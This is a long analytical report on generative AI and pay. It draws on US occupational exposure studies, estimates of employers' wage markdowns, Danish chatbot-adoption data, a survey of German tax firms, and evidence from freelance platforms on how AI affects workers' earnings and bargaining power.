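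| Years of experience | 14 years of schooling | 16 years, such as a bachelor's degree | 19 years, such as a law degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4% | −5% | −7% |
| 18 | −2% | −3% | −5% |
| 30 | −3% | −4% | −6% |

Junior lawyers lose most, followed by those near the end of their careers, and mid-career lawyers lose least. However, each additional year of practice now closes more of the gap between junior lawyers and their seniors than it did before.

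Even the largest of these losses is small compared with the 19% shortfall in young people's employment, so they do not clearly contradict the finding that base pay has hardly diverged. The estimates may also overstate the losses, because employers who were short of staff after the pandemic raised pay quickly in low-wage jobs. Lawyers, for example, may appear to have lost ground partly because waiters' pay rose faster.

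The changes in the value of schooling and experience are less vulnerable to this problem but have others. The fall in the value of schooling began after ChatGPT's release, and a test that used the start of the pandemic as the cutoff instead found no effect. But Levy Yeyati and colleagues found a fall of similar size when they compared two groups of occupations that both had low exposure to AI. That fall began before ChatGPT's release, which suggests that something other than AI can produce the same result.

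The survey also lacks exact pay figures for high earners. Until 2023 it recorded all pay above about $150,000 a year as that amount, and it then switched to recording an average for top earners. These rules affect 11.5% of responses in the exposed occupations but only 0.7% in the least exposed. The schooling result is almost unchanged if the old limit is applied throughout, but it nearly disappears if the new averages are treated as people's actual pay. The researchers reasonably object that using the averages gives every top earner the same wage, whatever their education. With either method, the survey provides little information about the pay of law partners or surgeons who earn far more than the limit.

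The early-career result is much weaker with the Eloundou ratings, and the late-career decline may have begun before ChatGPT. Ide and Talamàs predict that AI that can only advise helps the least knowledgeable people most, which should narrow the pay gap between beginners and more experienced colleagues. The early-career result counts against this prediction if it holds up.

The figures for junior workers are harder to interpret because hiring has fallen. If firms have become choosier, a beginner of ordinary ability may have lost more than the table shows.

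## Job moves and employers' power to set wages

An employee who could easily find another job can earn more without leaving, because her employer has to pay enough to keep her. Economists rarely see the offers people turn down, but they can measure how often people change employers and how much pay affects whether they stay. If few people leave because of low pay, an employer can pay less.

Azar and colleagues used this idea to study why pay might fall in occupations exposed to AI while employment holds steady. In addition to wages, they measured job moves, which give more direct evidence about workers' outside options than average pay does.

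### How quitting limits an employer's power

The separation elasticity is the percentage change in the rate of leaving when the wage rises by 1%. It is normally negative, but only its size matters here. A law firm with 100 lawyers might lose 15 and hire 15 each year. If its separation elasticity is 2, a 1% pay rise cuts the number who leave each year from 15 to 14.7 per 100 lawyers. If higher pay also attracts 2% more recruits, 15.3 lawyers join each year. The firm then grows until departures match arrivals, at about 104 lawyers. The 1% pay rise has made the firm about 4% bigger, which is twice the separation elasticity.

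Let each lawyer earn *w* and add *v* to the firm's revenue. Across 100 lawyers, a 1% rise costs the firm one extra *w*. It also brings in four more lawyers, and the firm makes *v* − *w* on each of them. The firm gains by raising pay until the cost and the benefit are equal:

4 × (v − w) = w

Dividing both sides by 4 × w gives (v − w) / w = 1/4. This is the markdown, so a lawyer who adds 125 earns 100. The general formula is:

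markdown = 1 / (2 × separation elasticity)

If the elasticity fell from 2 to 1, the markdown would double to 50%.

Here the firm sets a wage and each lawyer decides whether to stay, whereas in the bargaining formula they negotiate the wage. Outside options affect pay in both. The lawyer with a bargaining share of 0.05 earned 51.5 before the tool arrived. If her outside option fell from 50 to 45, her pay would fall by 9%, to 46.75.

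### Comparing jobs inside the same firm

The study covers American industries that employ many office workers and professionals, including information, finance and professional services. It takes median hourly pay for 431 occupations from 2018 to 2025 from the government's annual survey of employers. A second dataset, from Revelio, a company that compiles online CVs and professional profiles, covers about 1.7 million groups of workers up to June 2026. Workers in each group have the same occupation, employer and metropolitan area.

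Azar and colleagues used the Revelio data to compare more and less exposed occupations within the same firm and year, so a bank's decision to freeze pay for everyone, for example, would not affect the comparison. They also controlled for changes in each local job market and for how easily people can do each occupation's work from home. They fixed each group's exposure at its level on the day ChatGPT was released, so later changes in the jobs could not alter it.

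They report the difference between jobs at the 10th and 90th percentiles of exposure. A job at the 90th percentile is more exposed than nine-tenths of the sample. Applying the same calculation to their estimates for each year gives the following changes since 2022, after inflation:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median pay of all employees, official survey | −2.2% | −6.7% | −4.9% | no data yet |
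| Starting pay in new positions, Revelio | −3.9% | −4.1% | −7.7% | −10.8% |

The 2023 figure from the official survey could be due to chance. In both datasets, pay in more and less exposed jobs had moved together from 2018 to 2022.

These figures are relative, so they don't necessarily mean that anyone took a pay cut.

Job moves changed more than pay did. Before ChatGPT, about 10% of workers moved straight to another job each year, meaning they started it within 90 days. After ChatGPT, that rate fell by 2.8 percentage points more at the 90th percentile of exposure than at the 10th, a difference equal to 28.8% of the earlier average. The rate at which people left without starting another job within 90 days did not clearly change. However, some people may keep an old job listed on their profile while they look for a new one, which would hide some job losses.

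The difference in job moves between more and less exposed occupations was about the same in 2018 as in 2022. There is therefore little evidence that the later fall in job moves in exposed occupations was just a return to normal after an unusual hiring boom in 2021 and 2022.

The official survey shows no detectable change in employment, but its best estimate for 2025 is a fall of about 5%, with a plausible range from a fall of about 22% to a rise of 16%. For pay, the range is a fall of between about 1% and 9%. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that pay fell than that employment didn't.

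### Junior positions and large firms

Starting pay fell most in junior positions. The table again shows the difference between the 10th and 90th percentiles of exposure:

| Positions | Average change since ChatGPT | Change by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | −4.2% | −7.5% |
| Mid-level | −2.5% | −3.2% |
| Senior, excluding top executives | −1.8% | −1.8% |
| All positions | −5.8% | −10.8% |

Neither figure for senior positions is statistically distinguishable from zero.

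Starting pay fell for people of all ages in junior positions, and the largest estimated fall was for those over 40. An experienced worker who moves into a new field at a junior level may therefore be as vulnerable as a recent graduate. In mid-level positions, the decline was concentrated among people under 40. But the rate of leaving jobs fell in every combination of rank and age, including among senior staff, whose starting pay had not clearly changed.

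The table's bottom row shows a larger decline across all positions than at any single rank, which is odd. Weighting the ranks by their shares of new positions gives a fall of about 5% by 2026, roughly half the 10.8% in the table. A shift in recruitment towards lower-ranking jobs could explain the difference, but the payroll records show fewer young recruits in exposed occupations, which suggests the opposite shift. The figures may also differ because few firms recruit at every rank in every city each year, so the estimates for each rank come from different sets of jobs. For pay in a particular kind of position, 5% is probably a safer guide than 10.8%.

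The decline also varied by industry and firm size. For the same difference in exposure, average starting pay fell by about 8% in the information sector, 5% in finance and 4% in professional services, which include law and accounting. The study found no clear decline in real estate, management or administrative services. Starting pay fell by about 6% at firms with more than 250 employees, compared with 3% at firms with fewer than 50.

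An earlier version of the study, *AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025), compared firms with each other rather than occupations within a firm. It reported that starting pay at exposed firms had fallen by 6.3% for junior workers and 5.9% for mid-level workers. The newer comparison within firms is stronger, and it roughly halves the estimate for mid-level positions.

### Working out the markdown

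Azar and colleagues estimated separation elasticities, which measure how strongly workers' departures respond to pay. A firm that is losing staff may raise its offers, so a simple comparison of pay and departures could make high pay look like a cause of quitting. To avoid this, they divided occupations at random into two groups and used how well each firm generally paid in one group to predict its pay in the other. A firm that pays its accountants unusually well, for example, probably pays its programmers well too, whether or not programmers have been leaving.

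The average elasticity was 2.27, which implies a markdown of 22% under the formula. That is close to the roughly 25% implied by the Mexican experiment that Card discusses. The implied markdowns were about 20% for junior workers, 14% for mid-level workers and 15% for senior workers. Employers seem to have the most power over junior workers, whose starting pay also fell the most, although the study does not show that one caused the other.

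Azar and colleagues also estimated how the elasticity varies with exposure before and after ChatGPT. For the most exposed fifth of workers, it fell from 5.158 to 2.947. The markdown before ChatGPT was 1 / (2 × 5.158), or 9.7%, and afterwards it was 1 / (2 × 2.947), or 17.0%. The last column of the table shows what the change in the markdown alone would do to the pay of someone who adds as much to revenue as before:

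| Fifth of workers, by exposure | Elasticity before | Elasticity after | Markdown before | Markdown after | Implied change in pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least exposed | 1.874 | 1.356 | 26.7% | 36.9% | −7% |
| Second | 1.998 | 1.318 | 25.0% | 37.9% | −9% |
| Middle | 2.288 | 1.438 | 21.9% | 34.8% | −10% |
| Fourth | 2.646 | 1.618 | 18.9% | 30.9% | −9% |
| Most exposed | 5.158 | 2.947 | 9.7% | 17.0% | −6% |

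The markdown rose by 75% for the most exposed fifth of workers and by 38% for the least exposed fifth, which fits the idea that AI has given employers more power over exposed workers. But the most exposed started with such a small markdown that their implied loss of pay is the smallest of any group. A lawyer in the most exposed fifth who adds 100 to revenue would go from earning 91.2 to 85.5, while someone in the least exposed fifth would go from 78.9 to 73.1.

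The markdowns therefore can't explain why pay fell in exposed jobs relative to others. If the markdown estimates are right, the value of exposed workers' output must also have fallen or grown more slowly, perhaps because firms needed less of it. Even after ChatGPT's release, the most exposed workers had a much smaller markdown than the least exposed workers had before it.

Part of the change may have nothing to do with AI. Elasticities fell at every level of exposure, as one would expect if jobs became harder to find generally. Azar and colleagues cite research showing that workers respond less to pay when they have fewer alternatives, and that low-paid workers became more responsive to pay when employers were short of staff after the pandemic. But even the least exposed fifth has an average exposure score of 0.39, so AI could have affected that group too.

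Azar and colleagues warn that the markdowns are an illustrative calibration and do not measure what workers add to revenue. The formula assumes that recruitment responds to pay as strongly as quitting does, and that firms set pay to maximise profit without negotiating. It would not hold for a firm that pays everyone in a grade the same, or that pays more to motivate staff.

They also say their results could arise without employers gaining power independently of demand for workers. Firms may want fewer people for exposed work, or be choosier about whom they hire, or workers may find it hard to move into less exposed jobs. Each leaves a worker with fewer good alternatives. The threat to automate instead improves the firm's own fallback, but researchers cannot tell the two apart from data on job moves.

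### Higher pay for AI skills, lower pay around them

Workers who list generative AI skills on their profiles start on pay about 8 to 9% higher than colleagues in the same occupation, firm and city who don't. But where the share of people listing these skills is 10 percentage points higher, starting pay is 1.2 to 1.5% lower for workers with the same skills.

Both can be true at once, as an example based on the study's estimates shows. Pay is 100 where nobody lists AI skills:

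| Share of workers who list AI skills | Pay of those who list them | Pay of those who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 109 | 100 |
| Half | 103 | 94 |
| All | 97 | nobody in this group |

In every row where the two groups can be compared, people with AI skills earn 9% more than people without them. But once everyone has the skills, they all earn less than they did when nobody had them. Someone deciding whether to take a course would see the 9% premium, but couldn't use it to predict how pay would change if the whole profession took the course.

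The example extrapolates far beyond the estimates, because only about 0.5% of workers in the data list AI skills. It also treats a correlation as cause and effect, which Azar and colleagues advise against. People may add AI skills to their profiles because pay in their field is falling and they want to stand out.

The 9% premium may not be a reward for AI skills either. Senior workers list AI skills more often than junior ones, and Revelio estimates starting pay partly from job titles and seniority. Starting pay is about 70% higher on average for mid-level positions than for junior ones, so even a small difference in seniority between people with and without AI skills could produce much of the premium.

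Consultancies report larger premiums from job adverts, but those figures usually don't measure how much a worker would gain by learning to use AI. They may compare the pay of machine-learning engineers with that of payroll clerks. Comparing adverts within an occupation helps, but the firms that ask for AI skills may pay everybody more. For a lawyer thinking of learning to use AI tools, the comparison with colleagues in her own firm is a better guide, though even that may overstate her gain.

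### Why payroll records show so little change

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in ADP payroll records that base pay grew at similar rates in more and less exposed occupations. A 10.8% fall in starting pay would very likely have affected that comparison at least slightly.

Timing may be part of the explanation, since most employees agreed their salaries before ChatGPT existed. If new recruits replace 15% of a firm's staff each year, stay for good and keep whatever discount they started with, while everyone else's pay is unaffected, the starting-pay figures above imply that average pay would be only about 2.4% lower by the end of 2025. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no decline in pay among new recruits either.

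The decline could also come from the way Revelio estimates pay. Revelio has no record of what people earned in most positions, so it estimates starting pay from job adverts, salary-sharing websites, visa applications and a government survey, together with details such as the job title and location. However, the wages that employers state in adverts also fell, by 8.7% by 2026 at the 90th percentile of exposure relative to the 10th. This suggests that the estimates don't explain the decline, although adverts cover fewer jobs and the successful candidate may not get the advertised salary.

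The estimates are more sensitive to how the study weights different groups of workers. In the official survey, Azar and colleagues gave extra weight to occupations whose exposure was unusual for their field, to make occupations with high and low exposure more comparable. The table converts their alternative estimates into average falls in pay, using the same difference in exposure for every row from each dataset:

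| Version of the comparison | Average fall in pay since ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Official survey, main version | 4.6% |
| Weights calculated by a different method | 6.8% |
| Broader occupations | about 2.5% |
| Without the extra weights | 1.3% |
| Revelio starting pay, main version | 5.8% |
| Every group of workers counts equally | 2.5% |
| Only groups that recruited every year | 7.7% |
| Only differences within the same occupation | 10.6% |

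Pay falls in every version, which gives some confidence in the direction of the effect but less in its size. The payroll records show similar growth rates. A fall of 1.3% over about three years would be roughly consistent with them, but a fall of 6.8% would not.

The last row comes from the strictest test, which compares people who share a broad job title but do different detailed work, such as financial managers who are mostly treasurers at one firm and mostly fund managers at another. This removes the effect of anything that affected financial managers as a whole, including changes in demand after the pandemic. The decline is larger in this test, which counts against several rival explanations. But the result depends on fine distinctions between jobs, which profiles and exposure scores may not capture well.

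Differences between the samples might explain some of the disagreement. Azar and colleagues studied only six office-based sectors and found clear declines in three of them, while the payroll records cover the whole economy. A decline confined to those three sectors would be smaller in an average across all industries. But firm size makes the disagreement harder to explain, because large firms are over-represented in the payroll data and Azar and colleagues found the biggest declines at large firms.

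Selective hiring may be the best way to reconcile the two findings. An advert gives the pay for a position, while a payroll record gives the pay of the person hired. If a firm stops hiring weaker graduates, as in the earlier example, its average starting pay can rise even while it offers strong candidates less. Adverts could then show lower pay for a given kind of candidate while payroll records show a small rise. Allowing for recruits' education and experience hardly changes Azar and colleagues' results, but neither measure would distinguish stronger from weaker graduates with the same degree. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by matching adverts to the pay of the people hired.

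There is fairly good evidence so far that employers offer less for junior positions in exposed occupations, but weak evidence that established professionals have lost pay. The decline in job moves may matter more to established professionals than to junior staff. A senior lawyer whose salary hasn't changed could still have less leverage the next time she asks for a rise.

### The European Central Bank on wage bargaining

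Central banks watch bargaining power because wages usually rise after prices do, and this can keep inflation going. Philip Lane, the chief economist of the European Central Bank (ECB), discussed AI's part in this in a speech in Dublin in October 2026. According to WinFuture's *EZB-Chefökonom* (2026), a German news report that draws on Reuters, inflation was twice the ECB's 2% target, but Lane saw no sign that it was raising wage growth.

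Lane said AI had not yet changed trends in the labour market. But firms were hiring few people, so workers had less chance to demand pay rises to make up for higher prices. He added that AI's potential to replace some kinds of workers could also weaken their bargaining power, slow wage growth and reduce the labour share.

Low hiring weakens workers' bargaining position whatever causes it, so flat wages in Europe are not evidence that AI is responsible. Lane said AI may play a role, and WinFuture reports no estimate of how large that role might be. The American data on job moves support the first part of his reasoning, that workers with fewer job options can't ask for as much pay. Those data don't apply directly to Europe, where collective agreements set pay for many more workers and an individual's chance of a better offer may matter less.

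Inflation also makes it easier for employers to use whatever power they have. If prices rise by 4% a year, an employee who gets a 2% pay rise loses about 2% of her purchasing power without her employer having to propose a pay cut.

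## Do employers share the gains? Adoption records and employer surveys

The American studies of pay and job moves give every accountant the same exposure score, whether her employer provides chatbots or bans them. Adoption studies can compare accountants whose employers made different choices.

Employers differ in whether they encourage chatbot use, even for workers in the same occupation. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed Danish workers and found that occupation explained only about 11% of the variation in encouragement. Within an occupation, the firm's age, size, productivity and ownership explained about 1%.

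### Why adopters are not a random sample

People who use AI at work often had better-paid jobs to begin with. In the Danish data, chatbot users whose employers encouraged them earned about 9% more than similar workers who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to. Users without encouragement earned about 4% more. Both gaps existed before ChatGPT was released, so a researcher with survey data only from 2024 could have mistaken them for pay gains from using AI.

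Economists have before mistaken a wage gap between people who use a tool and people who don't for the tool's effect on pay. In 1993 Alan Krueger found that people who used computers at work earned considerably more than people who didn't, but in 1997 DiNardo and Pischke found that people who used pencils also earned more.

Firms also choose whether to encourage chatbots. The Danish firms that did were somewhat younger and more productive than others, and more likely to be privately owned, so they might have raised pay even without doing so.

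Randomized trials avoid this problem, but *Who Uses AI (and How)?* points out that they give the tool to everyone in one group, whereas in ordinary life higher-skilled and better-paid people use AI most. A tool that helps weaker workers most in a trial could therefore widen pay differences in practice if those workers rarely use it.

Adoption is also hard to measure. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) measures it by the share of a firm's job adverts that ask for generative AI skills. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that adverts capture the everyday use of chatbots, since a law firm can give all its lawyers ChatGPT without hiring any specialists.

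### Chatbot users in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard's main survey, in late 2024, covers about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accounting, law, journalism, software development and teaching. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024, so the study doesn't rely on workers to remember their pay.

Workers used chatbots much more when their employers promoted them. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 41% of workers had tried one at work and 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged use, supplied a company chatbot and offered training, 93% had tried one and 28% used one daily.

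Users reported saving about 3% of their working hours on average. The researchers calculated this from how often people used chatbots and how much time they said they saved on those days. Someone who saved between 15 and 60 minutes once a week, for instance, counts as saving 1.6%. The figure varied a good deal between professions, as did the way pay is set:

| Occupation | Working time that users say they save | Workers under collective agreements whose pay is set centrally |
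|---|---|---|
| Marketing professionals | 6.1% | 13% |
| Software developers | 5.6% | 0% |
| Legal professionals | 2.6% | 4% |
| Accountants | 1.6% | 9% |
| Teachers | 0.7% | 96% |

Humlum and Vestergaard estimated the effect on pay by comparing how users' and non-users' earnings changed after November 2022. If both groups' earnings grew by 5%, the estimated effect would be zero, however much more one group earned than the other. They also adjusted for differences in age, gender and experience, and for users' earnings having grown slightly faster before that date.

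The estimates for earnings, hours and hourly wages are all close to zero, and the 95% confidence interval rules out an average effect on earnings of more than 2% in either direction. Daily users did no better than occasional ones. Nor did people who said they saved more than an hour a day, or people whose employers provided all three kinds of support. No occupation showed a statistically significant effect, although the estimates for single occupations are much less precise.

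Consistent with the payroll records, 97.7% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings. *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) cites an estimate from an earlier version of the Danish study that only 3 to 7% of the productivity gains reached wages. At that rate, a worker who became 10% more productive would earn 0.3 to 0.7% more. The estimate relies on workers' own reports of their time and pay, and the payroll records are too imprecise to confirm an effect that small.

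Comparing users with non-users also misses any effect common to both. If the threat of automation had held down every accountant's pay equally, the estimate would still be zero. The Danish result is therefore compatible with the American finding that pay fell in exposed occupations relative to others. But Humlum and Vestergaard see no sign of such a fall in Denmark, where the 11 occupations kept a stable share of total earnings. They also cite Finnish research that found no difference in earnings between exposed and other occupations.

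Workplaces that encouraged chatbots had no unusual change in employment or total wages. Young people's jobs declined in several of the occupations studied, but about as much at workplaces that didn't encourage chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that encouragement could explain at most 0.14 percentage points of a 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of employment. That is nearly a quarter of the fall, so the data don't rule out that AI contributed to it.

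Occupational mobility was the exception. By December 2024, users' hours in their current occupation had risen by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users, because more users had recently moved into that occupation. Most of the movement was into IT support and, less clearly, office work. Teaching and accountancy, which require years of prior education, showed no such effect.

Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for chatbot users who changed occupation than for other Danish workers. This is the study's most hopeful result, and it fits Autor's argument that AI can open better jobs to more people. But most of the other workers did not change occupation, and people often do so because the new job pays more. A fairer test would compare these users with people who changed occupation without using a chatbot. People may also have taken up chatbots because they were new to the work.

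The records stop before most professionals had agents that could carry out long assignments, so they describe what happened to pay when AI saved people a few minutes a day.

### What German tax firms expect

Employers' plans give an earlier signal than pay records. Brüll and colleagues surveyed German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025 and analysed answers from 1,736 of them. Three-quarters were self-employed, and the typical firm had nine employees and revenue of about €1 million.

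The researchers first asked respondents what share of the core tasks in four occupations a computer could already do. They then showed randomly chosen respondents the official estimates from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency: 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors. Some saw two estimates, others saw all four, and a control group saw only their own guesses.

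Nearly everyone had guessed too low. People who saw all four estimates raised their own by between 9 and 13 points, depending on the occupation. The table shows how a change in beliefs of that size affected what they expected for their firms:

| Expected change in | Control group | Effect of the new beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +12.2% | +1.6 points |
| Profit | +10.4% | +2.6 points |
| Wages | +6.3% | +0.3 points |
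| Costs | +1.7% | −0.6 points (could be due to chance) |

Plans to hire and dismiss staff did not change, and a check of actual job adverts over the following months found no effect either.

The difference between the gains in profit and wages is larger in money than in percentage terms. Suppose a firm with revenue of €1 million pays its nine employees €400,000 in total and makes a profit of €300,000. The extra profit would be €7,800 and the extra pay €1,200, or about €133 per employee. In most of these firms, the profit goes to a tax adviser who owns the business, so this skilled professional gains as an owner rather than through wages.

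Brüll and colleagues conclude that employers don't intend to share the gains proportionally, and two features of the industry strengthen their case. A government schedule fixes the fees for many standard services, so competition can't easily pass the gains on to clients, and firms earn more mainly by serving more clients. Tax clerks are also scarce, with more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed clerk in 2023. Employers expected the new technology to add 7.3 points to the growth of clerks' hourly revenue, compared with 3.6 points for tax advisers, but scarcity and expected productivity gains weren't enough to secure clerks a rise.

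The experiment measures expectations, though, and owners may end up paying more than they plan. The official estimates also describe tasks that software could take over completely, and bookkeeping programs could already do much of a clerk's work before generative AI. Seeing such estimates might have made employers think of clerks as easier to replace, so it is mildly reassuring for employees that expected wages rose at all.

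### Firms that grew or paid more after adopting AI

Other studies are more favourable to workers. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, estimate that adopting AI raised labour productivity at European firms by 4% without reducing employment. The gains were concentrated in medium-sized and large firms and depended on firms also spending on software, data and training. Workers at the adopting firms earned higher wages, but this difference reflects which firms adopt AI and is not evidence that adoption raised pay. The Danish data show that such a gap can predate the technology.

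*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked 21,559 US firms' spending on AI to records of their staff. The spending data come from Ramp, which handles card and bill payments for businesses. Firms that spent most on AI increased their headcount by about 10% after adopting it, and their entry-level headcount by 12%. Firms that spent little showed no clear change.

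These job figures also have an implication for pay. At the average separation elasticity Azar and colleagues estimated, a firm would need to raise pay by about 2% to expand its workforce by 10%. Heavy adopters may therefore have had to offer more, unless so many people wanted jobs that they could recruit at the old rate. It is equally possible that firms bought AI because they already expected to grow.

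Even for jobs, the evidence on how AI's effects vary with rank is inconsistent. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes a study by Hosseini and Lichtinger in which junior employment fell relative to senior employment at American firms that adopted AI, mainly because those firms hired fewer juniors. That result is hard to reconcile with the 12% rise among Ramp's heaviest spenders. The first study identifies adopters from job adverts and the second from payments, so they may cover different firms.

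In *New Skills, Higher Pay?*, Koll, Li and Tavares (2026) searched more than 53 million American job adverts from 2010 to 2024 for skills that employers rarely requested in 2010 and 2011 but often requested later, including AI-related ones. Adverts that asked for at least one new skill offered 2 to 4% more pay than others from the same firm, for the same occupation, in the same county and year. This suggests that employers will pay for some new skills when they recruit, but adverts don't show whether they give a rise to existing employees who learn the same skills.

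### What firms normally share

Economists call it rent-sharing when a firm passes on part of its own productivity gains to its workers. In *Firms and Labor Market Inequality*, Card, Cardoso and colleagues (2018) reviewed studies that follow workers and firms together. They found that pay rises by 0.5 to 1.5% when productivity rises by 10%, the range used earlier for the dermatologist and the lawyer. For someone paid 60 for every 100 of value she adds, that raise is 3 to 9% of the extra value.

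When firms share gains with workers, they share them unevenly. Brüll and colleagues cite a study of patents by Patrick Kline and three co-authors, which found that workers received only part of the surplus from an invention and that their share depended heavily on their position and length of service. Cho and Krueger found that sharing within firms favours higher earners. In another German case, closer to professional work, the government unexpectedly raised the fees it set for architects and engineers by 10%. Employers' net income rose by 8%, but their employees' wages didn't rise.

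This research provides a better benchmark for AI than the assumption that pay should rise as fast as output. The next table applies the usual rate of sharing to each of the productivity gains above, on the generous assumption that all the time saved becomes extra output:

| Group | Gain in productivity | Pay rise that normal rent-sharing predicts | What the study found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish chatbot users | 3% | 0.15–0.45% | No effect, with anything above 2% ruled out |
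| Danish marketing professionals who use chatbots | 6.1% | 0.3–0.9% | No significant effect |
| European firms that adopted AI | 4% | 0.2–0.6% | Higher wages, perhaps from before adoption |
| German tax firms' expectations | 1.6% | 0.08–0.24% | 0.3% |

The Danish study rules out that users' pay rose in full proportion to the time they saved. It can't distinguish normal rent-sharing from none, because the rise that normal rent-sharing predicts is far smaller than the smallest effect the study could detect. The German employers plan to share slightly more than firms usually do, although the amount looks small next to their profits. Since the 0.3 figure could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.1 to 0.5 points, the safest reading is that they plan to treat gains from AI like any other gain.

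### Why the effects on pay are so small

The real gains are small, which explains much of it. A 3% saving wouldn't visibly raise pay if employers shared any normal portion of it, and workers may overestimate the saving, as the developers in METR's first trial did. Humlum and Vestergaard also cite a survey by Yotzov and colleagues of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, which found that generative AI was widespread but managers perceived little effect on productivity or employment.

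This explanation works less well for the heaviest users. Someone who saves 90 minutes a day gains about 19% of an eight-hour day, and normal rent-sharing would raise her pay by 0.9 to 2.8%. A raise in the upper part of that range should have been detectable in the Danish data, but people who reported large time savings earned no more than before.

Slow wage adjustment probably matters less than one might expect. Most of the Danish workers negotiate with their employers every year, and individual earnings changed a lot over the two years. Software developers, whose pay is almost entirely open to local negotiation, did no better than teachers. People who were already using ChatGPT in 2023 didn't benefit either, though they had at least one full round of negotiations in which to do so. Two years may still be too short if employers wait to see whether a gain lasts.

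Of the workers who saved time, 85% spent some of it on other tasks, while only 7% took more breaks and 6% took more leisure. If those tasks are worth less to the firm than the ones AI sped up, output rises by less than the time saved suggests. Some of the tasks exist only because of AI. Checking quality, ethics and compliance made up 35% of the new AI-related work that people described, and teachers mentioned detecting homework that pupils had written with a chatbot. If a teacher saves an hour on lesson plans and spends it checking essays for chatbot use, there is no extra output to justify higher pay.

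Some workers might also accept the same pay because AI makes their jobs more pleasant, but only a fifth of users said that chatbots had made them more satisfied with their work.

Weak bargaining power could explain the rest, including why heavy users' pay did not rise. Anyone can subscribe to a chatbot, so using one gives a worker no advantage over rival candidates or a possible replacement. If she uses it without her manager's knowledge, she can hardly cite it in a salary negotiation. Chatbot users in Denmark were only slightly more likely than others to change employers, so there is little sign that rival firms were bidding for them.

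German tax clerks are in a stronger position, and their case suggests that employers' plans may understate what they will eventually pay. Each employer in the experiment was thinking about its own firm. If every tax firm can serve more clients per clerk at fees fixed by the government, they will all want more clerks and have more money to hire them. An owner who plans a 0.3% raise may then have to compete with a firm offering 5%.

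## Professionals who sell their own work: freelancers, translators and lawyers

A freelance translator or a lawyer in sole practice chooses her own AI tool, pays for it and keeps the fee. If the tool halves the time a job takes, she initially gets the saving, whereas a German tax clerk has to wait for her employer to share the gains.

But in the bargaining example, the lawyer who owned her tool earned 100 partly because her firm couldn't use the tool without her. A freelancer's rivals and clients can subscribe to the same chatbot she uses. A client who can get a passable draft from it has a better fallback, just as a firm does when it can replace an employee.

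Freelance markets also show AI's effects early. This is partly because clients on Upwork, a large freelance platform, hire people for short projects rather than for a bundle of tasks, as Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* points out.

### Freelance platforms since ChatGPT

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied Upwork freelancers before and after the release of ChatGPT and two image generators. Freelancers in the most affected occupations lost work and income. Those in writing-related services got 2% fewer jobs and earned 5% less per month, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). Earnings per job therefore fell by roughly 3%, because either prices fell or the jobs got smaller.

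A good record did not protect people. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) describes the evidence that top-rated freelancers lost most as suggestive.

Other early studies found larger falls in demand. Demirci and colleagues, cited in Hasan's *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), found that job posts for writing and coding that AI could easily do fell by 21% relative to more manual work within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived. *AI and Jobs* (2023) matched translators with similar freelancers in construction design and found that the translators accepted 9% fewer jobs. But web developers completed more jobs and earned more on average, according to the 2025 review.

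The latest evidence comes from *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026), which followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Siddiq and Zhang measured each field's exposure to AI by the share of its tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as directly exposed. The table compares the most exposed field, translation, with a field that has no exposure. A "strong profile" is one whose description, qualifications and client feedback predicted above-average demand before ChatGPT.

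| Relative change since ChatGPT | Whole period | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts per freelancer | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Extra demand for people with strong profiles | −6.2% | −10.3% |
| Extra demand for people with high posted rates | −3.2% (could be due to chance) | −7.9% |

The percentages are approximate because the study adds one to each person's quarterly contract count before taking logarithms. For someone who used to win two contracts a quarter, the 7% drop would mean about 10% fewer contracts.

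Freelancers with strong profiles therefore lost more than others in exposed fields, though they had started with more work. Siddiq and Zhang call this commoditisation. Clients who expect AI to even out the quality of work care less about who does it and more about the price. Clients may also trust profiles less now that AI can write them, but the study found that education and employment history, which are harder to embellish, also became less useful for predicting who got hired. Another possibility is that the clients who cared most about quality left the platform.

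The study counts contracts, not income. Clients paid a fixed price for 61% of them, so a freelancer who worked faster could have won fewer contracts and still earned more per hour. The posted rates all come from March 2026, so they can't show whether freelancers cut their prices. The study also leaves out freelancers who had closed their accounts by then, so it probably misses some of the worst losses.

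Expertise still seems to help in some fields. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes research by Teutloff and colleagues, who found that in work that AI complements, such as machine learning programming, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices. This fits the expertise model, in which experts gain when a tool leaves them the hard part of the job.

### "I can do this with AI, too"

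Hasan's interviews suggest how a chatbot can lower a freelancer's fee even if her client never uses it. He spoke to 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025. One, who does search engine optimisation and social media marketing, said clients sometimes offered her less than she asked for. When she asked why, they told her, "I can do this with AI, too."

Such a claim works in a negotiation if the freelancer believes it, or believes that the client does. Measures of exposure based on what AI can actually do would miss this effect.

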